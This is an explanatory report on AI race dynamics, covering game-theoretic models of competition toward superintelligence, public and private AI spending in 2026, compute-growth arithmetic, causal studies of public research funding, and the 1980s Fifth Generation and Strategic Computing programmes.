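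Emery-Xu and colleagues use the history of missiles to show how secrecy can keep a country that is behind from being discouraged. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and give in. The Americans did think they were behind, but they couldn't tell by how much, and they built faster. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, fits the case in which the gap is small and both sides can see it. The United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

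In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own care does less to protect it. This version seems closer to AI, where a company in second place also trains and tests powerful models.

### A winner who may not control the result

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* starts from the assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that, under those assumptions, a race gives the trailing state a reason to attack and raises the risk of losing control over the AI and of damaging liberal democracy. They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

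In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two states values winning at 1, mutual restraint at 0.7, a rival's victory at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0, and that any race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 1 − p, which beats 0.7 only when p is below 30%. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if they put the risk at 20%, because each would race even if the other held back, but in a trust dilemma if they put it at 40%. Supporters and opponents of racing therefore disagree partly about how likely the winner is to lose control.

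If the rival is going to race anyway, the risk of catastrophe doesn't change which choice is better. Racing gives an even chance of 1 or 0.2, for an average of 0.6, while holding back gives 0.2. A probability p of catastrophe multiplies both payoffs by 1 − p, so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on this cancellation. Its players deploy early however terrible the catastrophe would be, because it falls on winner and loser alike. Older models could avoid this result. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the main risk falls on the developer that ignores safety, which gives that developer its own reason to be careful.

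The cancellation works only if one racer is as dangerous as two. If a second racer adds danger, as extra teams usually do in Armstrong's model, a state that holds back makes itself safer, and p matters again. *Against racing to AGI* also objects that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers think, and that a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But even in a trust dilemma, both sides race if neither can tell what the other is doing.

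### Competitors that can slow down

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of caution once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a full stop to the maximum. Safety knowledge advances steadily on its own. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

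When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, nonstop racing isn't stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. In between, racing and a shared safe pace are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Then both outcomes are stable when the hazard rate is between 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favor the safe pace.

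Fudenberg and Koh found that this pace is harder to sustain if a company can keep a new model hidden before deploying it, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because of timing. If everyone makes a single choice at once, a team can use knowledge only to judge whether cutting corners would benefit it, but firms that can respond to each other can also use it to make their own restraint depend on their rival's.

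In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, and if the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a similar position in January 2026, saying he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. In the model, though, if each firm is doubtful enough that its rival would ever stop, both race until disaster strikes. At middling levels of trust, faster detection of a rival's stop can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

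In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantified how much rivalry shortens the time between AI automating machine learning engineering and AI surpassing human scientists in every field.

| | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four racing companies | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 27.7 months | 53% |
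| Three companies, speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule on research | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that three companies would move at that speed. The comparisons between cases are more informative than the absolute figures. Removing the prize for being first accounts for most of the effect, though its share falls if the assumed danger is lower. The common rule is also extreme, since it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for making models more capable. If the rule could delay the end by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

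The companies in Gan's model respond to safer technology much as the states in Stafford's do. When Gan raises the share of computing that every company must spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, because the companies also put more into capability research. In his model, an agreement that audits safety without limiting speed, like the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't slow the race.

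Sharing discoveries slows the race. If every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and the companies in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also helps foreign competitors, which the model omits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a bargain can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, depending partly on how far ahead the leader is.

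The players in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. States differ from companies in two ways that matter here. A government can impose a common rule on its own companies, though not on foreign ones, while a company can't impose one on its competitors. And a company that loses the race loses money, while a state may fear for its survival, so enmity, in Armstrong's terms, may be higher between states than between the companies that make the decisions about safety.

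Public money could also change how careful private companies are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, they race even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it, because dropping out would not protect it from a catastrophe. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make development safer if there are few enough firms.

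*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, also reports a case for a government project that puts safety ahead of speed, because it could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. Neither the Genesis Mission nor Noetra tests this idea, because neither is close enough to the frontier for the leading companies to respond to it.

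## Whether public money brings general AI sooner

In the formal models of a race, extra spending brings the discovery sooner no matter who pays. In practice, public money does this only if it buys something that companies would have bought later or not at all.

### Public and private spending in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned up to $828 billion of capital spending (on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips) in 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* forecasts 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) of capital spending by China's big technology and telecom companies, about twice what they spent in 2025.

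| Who spends | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American companies | Up to $828 billion | 2026, company forecasts | All capital spending |
| Large Chinese technology and telecom companies | $139 billion | 2026, forecast | AI infrastructure |
| US government | More than $5 billion | Pledged in July 2026, years not given | Genesis Mission |
| Chinese government | Up to $56 billion | 2025, Bank of America forecast | Public part of capital spending on AI |
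| Japanese government | $2.4 billion | Fiscal 2026 | Subsidy for Noetra's model |
| Russian government | About $1.3 billion a year | Average of a six-year promise from 2024 | Data Economy, which also covers internet access and digital services |

These amounts don't measure the same thing. The American companies' total includes some spending that has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but only $51.1 billion of that went to its cloud computing business, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The Chinese companies include the state-owned telecom operators, so both Chinese rows may include state money. The table also leaves out tax breaks, cheap electricity and classified programs.

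No correction of this kind could close the gap in the United States. The five companies spend as much as the whole Genesis pledge about every two days. The Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for autonomy, most of it for vehicles, equals another six days of their spending. Public money matters more in China, where the bank's high estimate of government spending is about 40% of what the companies were expected to spend a year later.

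Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have also raised their combined planned spending for 2026, from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. Rhodium Group puts China's AI buildout at 15–20% of America's, which supports the ratio of one-fifth over that of one twenty-third.

### From money to capability

Money can improve a model by paying for compute, better algorithms, data or skilled people. Compute is the easiest to measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its regularly updated *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Together, these would increase compute about 5.2-fold a year, close to the estimated growth. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for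 roughly three quarters of the growth in compute, and better chips account for the rest.

Better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The change in method seems to have more than doubled the pace, although reasoning models also use more compute while they answer. A small research grant could in principle produce the next such idea, but officials can't reliably predict which grant will.

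A government can sometimes supply data that companies can't buy. It can also pay for researchers, but training new ones takes years, so in the short run higher salaries mostly move experienced people from one employer to another.

### What a doubling of compute is worth

Suppose that frontier training compute grows g-fold a year. A developer that multiplies its compute by k, once, moves ahead on the trend by

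12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months

where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a one-off doubling is worth 5.5 months. At Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold growth, it is worth 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold, which makes a doubling worth between 4.6 and 6 months.

If agencies spent the entire $5 billion Genesis pledge on chips and divided them among the five companies, the companies' capital spending would in effect rise by 0.6%, equal to about a day and a half of growth at the trend rate. The money could do far more if it all went to one leading developer for one training run, but no Genesis program does that.

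The estimated effect is larger for China. Bank of America's high estimates for 2025 put China's AI spending at 700 billion yuan, including 400 billion from the government. If the government money disappeared and companies replaced none of it, spending would fall to three sevenths of that total. At the same fivefold growth rate, that would set Chinese developers back about six months. The real effect is probably smaller, because companies would replace some of the money and because money isn't their only constraint. According to Rhodium Group, Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it had difficulty getting chips.

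The formula equates compute with progress, which is a large simplification. Doubling compute moves a developer ahead once but leaves the growth rate unchanged, so gaining another five months requires another doubling. Only the leaders' compute affects when the first general AI arrives, so doubling Noetra's budget would probably not change the date. The formula also ignores the time it takes to install the chips and learn how to use so many at once. Some abilities, such as storing new long-term memories, may need a new method, not just more chips.

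Growth in training compute may also slow. Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027 because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If nothing replaced that source of growth, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a doubling would equal about 6.5 months of growth.

Chip supply is another limit, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Leading developers can increase their computing power faster than that for now by taking a larger share of the total, but Epoch AI warns in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that this could end within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on chip production. If their computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling it would equal nine months of growth.

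Private money could run short too. Five big American technology companies had $191 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) in 2025 but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and they raised $163 billion in debt over those six months. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If private money did run short, a given amount of public money would speed up progress toward general AI more than it does during the boom.

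### A project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates how large a training run the United States could carry out if it spent the same share of its economic output on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the moon landing. The Manhattan Project's peak share would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's share at the peak of the Apollo program, about 0.8% of output, would be $244 billion.

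One estimate is based on the government spending at the Apollo level for three years, with 80% going to hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing every year. Using all the chips for 100 days would then allow a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A second method in the same study pooled the AI chips that American companies were already on course to own, equivalent to 27 million Nvidia H100s, and gave about 3 × 10²⁹. The study's final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which would be about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

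Private spending has since exceeded what was assumed. Five companies plan to spend $828 billion in 2026, more than three times the Apollo amount of $244 billion. If the US government added the Apollo amount and enough chips were available, the total would rise by 29%, equal to about two months of growth at the trend rate. Adding the Manhattan amount instead would equal one month of growth.

Pooling existing resources is now the larger part of the case for a national project. Berg and Ho estimated that it would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, enough to move it ahead by about a year. Pooling would require legal authority more than money. But it would take chips from other developers and their customers, and a single project would lose the benefit of several teams trying different ideas. If its one team chose a poor method, the project could lose the year it had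 gained.

They estimated that the pooled chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use, but this looked manageable because the United States already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027. They were less sure about supply, since a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and about timing, since developers normally carry out smaller trial runs before a very large one. Their date assumed three years of spending, so a project that began in 2027 could not meet it.

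### What the causal studies found

Public research money can lead companies to spend more of their own money on the same work (crowding in) or less (crowding out). Comparing funded industries with unfunded ones doesn't show which happens, because governments often fund industries that are already doing well.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, got around this problem by using defense budgets. Wars, elections and terrorist attacks change a country's total military research spending for reasons that have little to do with any one industry's prospects. A rise in the total brings more research money to aerospace than to textiles. They used these predictable differences to estimate how public research money affects private research spending in 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years. They also studied French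 companies from 1980 to 2015.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" reports that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5–6% more privately funded research, an effect called crowding in. In American aerospace, $3.03 billion of defense research in 2002 led to an estimated $1.95 billion of additional private research, or 64 cents per public dollar.

The percentages don't carry over directly to frontier AI. Federal AI contracts and grants have averaged about $1.7 billion a year. If a 10% increase raised the five companies' capital spending by 5%, $170 million of public money would bring in more than $40 billion of private spending, which isn't believable. The aerospace rate is a more sensible guide. At that rate, the whole Genesis pledge would bring in about $3 billion of private spending, assuming AI companies respond as aircraft makers did when the government was one of their main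 customers.

Moretti and colleagues also found that public research money in one country raised private research spending in the same industry abroad. For example, more American money for chemical research led German chemical companies to spend more on theirs. If AI works the same way, a government that funds research to get ahead of a rival will also speed up the rival's research. General AI would arrive sooner, but the country that paid might gain no lead.

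The best causal evidence on AI companies comes from Chinese police contracts. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. A firm that works for the police often gets access to surveillance video, which it can use to train software for both the police and shops. Some police forces had far more cameras per resident than others, so their contracts came with more data.

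The researchers measured how each firm's output changed after its first police contract, then compared firms with data-rich contracts to firms with data-poor ones. Over three years, the data-rich group released about 1.9 more commercial products per firm, a 20.2% increase over the pre-contract level. It also released 2.9 more products for government. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts. Because all the firms had police contracts, prestige and political connections are unlikely to explain the gap.

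This is good evidence that public data can help private AI companies, and that work for the state need not crowd out commercial work. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which learn mostly from text that companies can collect themselves, unlike video of a whole city's streets, which no shop or startup could film. The finding is more relevant to Noetra's factory recordings or to the scientific data that the US Department of Energy is gathering for Genesis-Science-1. The researchers also measured output by counting products, and a product such as a shopper-tracking program does not bring general AI closer.

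The evidence on state investment is descriptive. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced $184 billion of AI investments by Chinese government funds to 9,623 firms. Of these firms, 4,115 also received private venture capital, and the government had invested first in about 71% of them. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money had come through another fund, which suggests they were responding to the government's choice as well as its money.

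Government funds tended to pick companies with weaker records. Firms backed by private funds had produced about three times as much software before the investment. The government-backed firms then increased their output by around 500%, faster than the privately backed ones, though fast growth is easier from a low base. Officials may have spotted promising companies early, or private investors may have waited to see which companies had political support. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the returns justified the cost. They identified AI firms by searching business registrations for words such as "automation" and "big data", so most of the companies have little to do with frontier models.

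### How public money can do little or slow things down

Crowding out is most likely when companies can't get more of what they need at any reasonable price. Moretti and colleagues give the example of specialized engineers. If their number is fixed, a government that hires more of them leaves fewer for everyone else.

Chips are also in short supply. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. When a government buys 100,000 chips for fusion research during a shortage, it mostly changes who gets them. That may help fusion research while slightly slowing progress toward general AI. Over several years, the extra orders should lead manufacturers to produce more chips, which weakens the objection that government purchases mostly redistribute them.

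Public investors can also draw money toward the wrong companies. ECGI's *The hidden tradeoff in public venture capital* argues that Chinese state funds may be crowding out entrepreneurs in sectors the government doesn't favor, leaving fewer lively startups. Government-led funds supplied 41% of Chinese fund capital in 2023, up from 30% in 2020, and the share reached 78% with state-owned companies included. But Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* describes this growth as the state partly filling a gap left by the collapse of private investment since 2021, so the rising share is poor evidence that the state pushed private money out.

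More money might make a visible difference at DeepSeek, whose founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Yet Rhodium Group expects any larger push by state-led investors to remain focused on chips rather than frontier laboratories. That might still be the better use of the money, because a well-funded DeepSeek would need chips to buy, but it delays any effect on frontier models until chip factories produce more.

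Secrecy has mixed effects. Outside researchers can't build on classified results, so a secret program may repeat others' work and contribute nothing to it, which is an old criticism of defense research. Moretti and colleagues' results suggest that secrecy didn't cancel the benefits of defense research on average, but their data cover ordinary defense research, much of which companies could reuse. A secret national laboratory for general AI would share much less, so it might move its own country ahead while slowing everyone else.

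### Permits, power and guaranteed purchases

Developers who already have money may gain more from faster construction than from more funding. If compute grows fivefold a year, opening a data center six months early is worth as much as opening it on time with 2.2 times as many chips. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so a permit that saves six months would be worth far more than most grants.

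Power, too, costs little relative to its importance. Berg and Ho estimate that generating 7.4 gigawatts with gas would cost about $8 billion, roughly 1% of three years of Apollo-scale spending. But past power plants of more than 3 gigawatts took around five years to build, and the chips can't run without electricity. Berg and Ho suggest that Washington could get the equipment sooner by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put its own orders first. These figures indicate how valuable faster approval could be, but they don't show how much time Trump's order on data centers has saved.

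Another government contract for chatbots would add little, because the biggest AI companies already make guaranteed purchases, which are promises to buy a product before the seller has built it. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, while the Pentagon's agreements with four AI laboratories were capped at $200 million each.

Guarantees could do more for suppliers that need customers for longer than the AI boom may last. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years and its data centers seven to 40. A company building a power plant may want a buyer for decades, and a chip manufacturer needs about two years for a major factory upgrade, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. By promising to buy unused electricity or chips, a government might get power plants and chip factories built at little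 cost if the boom continued, but taxpayers would have to pay for the unused output if it ended.

### Whether fear of a rival moves the money

Exaggerating the foreign threat helps executives and politicians get permits, contracts and votes. Their spending is therefore better evidence than what they say, though it is harder to interpret.

The large American companies mostly defend their AI spending to shareholders on commercial grounds. In October 2026, Amazon said it was adding capacity for business customers and expected its cloud business to grow by more than 40% a year. Fitzgerald counted references to superintelligence in the companies' results and found none for Amazon or Alphabet. Investors also judged the spending as a business matter. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value on October 30, partly because investors were worried about AI spending and shrinking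 cash flow. None of this suggests that the companies keep spending because they fear China, although fear of one another may be a reason.

ByteDance's spending is clearer evidence that rivalry between states changes what companies buy. In May 2026 it raised its planned capital spending for the year by at least 25% and gave a larger share to Chinese AI chips. According to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), the company wanted to reduce its geopolitical risk and heed Beijing's call. But the AI boom and rising memory prices also contributed to the larger budget, so rivalry doesn't explain the whole increase. If the Chinese chips are worse, ByteDance could end up with less computing power for its money.

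Lawmakers spend more on research when they feel threatened. American military research spending rose under President Reagan, fell after the Cold War and grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the September 11 attacks. Moretti and colleagues, whose method depends on such swings, estimate that the increase after September 11 added only 0.005 percentage points to yearly American productivity growth. A large reaction to a threat can therefore have a very small effect on technology as a whole.

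Congress has not yet reacted to China's AI in this way. Members of both parties cited China in the debate over science funding, but both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request for an AI and quantum office. The argument may have influenced permits and trade rules more, since these cost the treasury little. Researchers could try to separate fear from ordinary enthusiasm for AI by comparing budgets just before and after a foreign surprise, such as the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. They would need to check whether spending rose more in areas where China had caught up than in areas where it had not.

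## What the government AI programmes of the 1980s achieved

In 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. American and British programmes followed within two years, and the Soviet Union began a smaller one in 1985. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) describes a global race that lasted more than a decade. Because that race is over, its results can be compared with the promises and warnings used to justify its funding.

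### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's trade and industry ministry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Engineers defined the four earlier generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to large-scale chips. The fifth was supposed to be defined by its ability to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Noetra's subsidy for fiscal 2026 alone is seven times that cost.

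Computer makers lent engineers to a new research institute, ICOT, which built its plans around logic programming. A logic program lists facts and rules from which the computer searches for a proof, whereas an ordinary program lists the steps the computer should take. Suppose the program contains the facts that Ken is Aiko's father and Aiko is Yuki's mother, plus a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Asked for Yuki's grandfather, the computer finds Yuki's mother, Aiko, and then Aiko's father, Ken. With thousands of rules, most search paths fail, so ICOT planned machines in which many processors would search at the same time.

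The project therefore depended on logic being a good basis for machine intelligence, and on special parallel computers running it much better than ordinary ones. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, by two Swedish evaluators, Haridi and Sundström, also describes the project's goals as combining knowledge processing with highly parallel hardware.

ICOT built most of what it had designed. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the engineers first built machines that made one inference at a time, then parallel ones with about 1,000 processors in total. They wrote a parallel programming language, KL1, and an operating system, PIMOS. Their test programs, which included legal reasoning and automatic theorem proving, ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor.

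Few customers wanted the specialized machines that resulted. Manufacturers sold so many general-purpose chips that they could afford to improve them every year, and the specialized machines soon lost their advantage. Companies would also have had to rewrite their software in an unfamiliar language. A more serious problem was that people had to write the facts and rules by hand, which is slow for law and nearly impossible for recognizing a face.

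Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that critics have judged the project by the wrong standard, because its purpose was basic research for the international community and never commercial success. Consistent with this, Japan announced in June 1992 that it would open the results to everyone at home and abroad, according to Hwang (1992) in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, a Korean assessment of the project's merits and faults. But basic research can also fail if few other researchers take up its approach.

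The project did better as a way of organizing people. Japanese researchers rarely changed employers, and Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that a temporary institute staffed by borrowed researchers was an effective way around this. They thought its most important benefit was helping knowledge spread beyond the project, but they doubted that it could be a model for later projects. Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* compared companies' patents before, during and after they took part in many government-sponsored Japanese consortia. The consortia seemed to work best when they concentrated on basic research, so ICOT's poor sales don't mean that the format was wrong.

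### How Americans used the Japanese threat

The best-known warning about Japan's project came in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), in which the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan was about to take over another American invention. The journalist Neil Birss called the book "a call to arms" in his review, *Computers that think in Japanese?*, and quoted the British electronics entrepreneur Clive Sinclair, who recommended it to anyone concerned with computers in Britain. In the calmer *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the AI pioneer John McCarthy presented the project as one Japanese attempt to stop copying and produce a share of the world's science.

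Feigenbaum also testified to Congress, where he suggested the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) as part of the American response. DARPA, which funds risky research for the Pentagon, had long paid for his work. He therefore stood to gain if Congress believed his warning, though that doesn't make the warning insincere.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, was already proposing a large new program in the fall of 1981, just as Japan unveiled its own. He and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used the threat of Japanese competition to seek funding from Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later. This worked so well that a senior congressional aide urged him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting for the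 first year. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history of the program, bases this account on interviews with DARPA's leaders and on the agency's records.

| Program | Years | Cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1993 | $417 million | Government |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion | DARPA |
| MCC, United States | From 1983 | About $300 million in eight years | Member companies |
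| Alvey, Britain | Five years from 1983 | £350 million | Government, about £200 million; companies, the rest |

### Strategic Computing and its three demonstrations

The United States spent more than twice as much responding to Japan's Fifth Generation project as Japan spent on the project itself. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Better chips would go into parallel computers, which would run the AI software for three military systems. Kahn wanted to fund the research and see what it made possible. Cooper insisted on naming the military systems in advance, because Congress and the armed services would pay for products, and he chose one for each service.

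The army's project was a driverless vehicle that the defense company Martin Marietta built and tested near Denver. The eight-ton machine followed a road by camera and was easily confused by things such as shadows, asphalt patches, dirt from other vehicles' wheels, or low autumn sun reflecting off pebbles in the tarmac. A program that worked on flat ground failed on hills, and one that handled hills failed on curves. By November 1987 the vehicle could average 14 kilometers an hour and steer around trash cans. The army showed little interest, and one officer complained that something so big, slow and white would make an easy target. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988.

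The Pilot's Associate was meant to give the air force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. Lockheed and McDonnell led competing teams and paid half the cost, hoping for an advantage in the contest to build the next fighter. They produced some useful components, but DARPA ended the project before either team had built a complete assistant.

The navy's planning software was a success. One program, FRESH, monitored the readiness of ships in the Pacific and helped choose which to send where. By 1987 it did in 90 minutes what took the fleet's staff 15 hours, and the navy used it routinely. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who developed a related system for aircraft carriers had no security clearance, so they worked with invented data and had to guess what the navy would enter.

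A later addition, DART, planned the movement of troops and equipment. The army used it in 1990 to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Some people say DART repaid everything the program spent on AI, but Roland and Shiman report this claim without a calculation to support it.

Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, worked when the task was narrow and the specialists could state their rules. The plan had called for general versions adaptable to any subject, but no contractor managed to build one. Computer vision fell even further short of its goals. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program never joined its parts into the promised intelligent machine. Around 1990 its managers turned to raw computing speed for science and engineering. By the program's end in 1993, machine intelligence had quietly disappeared from the plan, and Congress never asked for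 an accounting.

### Companies, Britain and the Soviet Union

American companies organized their own response. William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called industry leaders together in 1982, and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) opened the following year with 19 member companies. Members chose which research to fund and got exclusive rights to the resulting patents for three years. IBM and AT&T stayed out, possibly because they feared antitrust trouble. Congress then reduced the legal risk, and more than 173 research consortia had registered by 1991.

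MCC's most ambitious AI project, Cyc, began in 1984. Its staff tried to write down common sense as a vast set of logical statements, and the work was still unfinished decades later. The enthusiasm for research consortia like MCC rested on thin evidence. According to *Japanese Research Consortia*, Western governments promoted them less because of economic theory than because Japan seemed to have used them with great success.

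Britain's Alvey program paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software, AI and interface design. Ray (1993) treats it as a case study of Europe's response to the Fifth Generation. Alvey built lasting contacts between industry and universities, but it didn't save the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, which had lent engineers to ICOT, bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

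Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* describes such changes as the Japanese project's main effect abroad. Before the project, companies and universities in Europe had very little contact, even within the same country.

The Soviet Union set up a temporary research group called START in Novosibirsk in 1985. Over about three years, the group worked on parallel computers and AI software and built a processor called Kronos. Soviet chip factories were well behind those in the West, and the group broke up before its designs led to much. Military work was secret, so START may not have been the whole Soviet effort.

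### What lasted

Speech recognition was the clearest technical gain. In 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognize 1,000 words of continuous speech with 95% accuracy, but it took ten times as long as the speaker did. In 1989 the university's Sphinx system reached 94% at nearly the speed of speech, from any speaker. Sphinx learned statistical patterns from recorded speech, whereas the expert systems relied on rules written by people. DARPA also gave every team the same recordings each year and compared their error rates, an early version of today's benchmarks.

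DARPA's money also helped establish computers with thousands of processors. The agency bought machines from Thinking Machines, a startup that filed for bankruptcy in 1994. It supported a series of designs at Intel, whose Delta set a speed record in 1991. Roland and Shiman credit the program with helping to persuade a skeptical field that such computers could work. They remained very hard to program, except for problems that divide easily into similar pieces.

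Training a modern neural network is one of those problems. But the 1980s machines led only indirectly to today's AI chips, since Nvidia developed its chips for video games. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist who reviewed the plans for the Pentagon, had anticipated something like this. He dissented from the plans and recommended building on powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving without government direction.

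DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped 100 students earn doctorates and 120 earn master's degrees in computer science. Graduates can change fields when a method fails, so funding their training was less risky than funding expert systems. The programme also helped pay for a service that manufactured chips designed by university researchers.

### Whether the rivalry sped up AI

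Rivalry clearly raised spending. The money for Strategic Computing was added to DARPA's existing computing budget, so other researchers didn't have to lose their grants. But fear of Japan didn't protect the funding for long. When Congress turned to cutting the deficit, the budget of DARPA's computing office fell from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million in July.

The effect on progress is harder to judge. Roland and Shiman report that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, but they credit many programs and companies for this, including Microsoft. The funding probably brought earlier advances in speech recognition and parallel computing, but it did not produce the machine intelligence that DARPA had described.

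The methods that failed, logic programming and expert systems, were already popular when the race began. The race mainly meant that several countries invested in them at the same time. Neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie today's language models, got little attention at first, though Carnegie Mellon later used them in an autonomous vehicle that reached 62 miles an hour. It would be unfair to blame the rivalry for this neglect, because the computers and data of 1983 were too limited for neural networks to do very much.

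Cooper's promises to Congress of specific products did more harm. They led to public demonstrations with deadlines, which led to shortcuts. Martin Marietta's engineers used software that assumed the road was flat because they had a test to pass. They were also too busy preparing the vehicle for its next demonstration to let university researchers try riskier ideas on it. Cooper might have demanded products even without the alarm about Japan, but that alarm helped him get money for products that were beyond the available technology.

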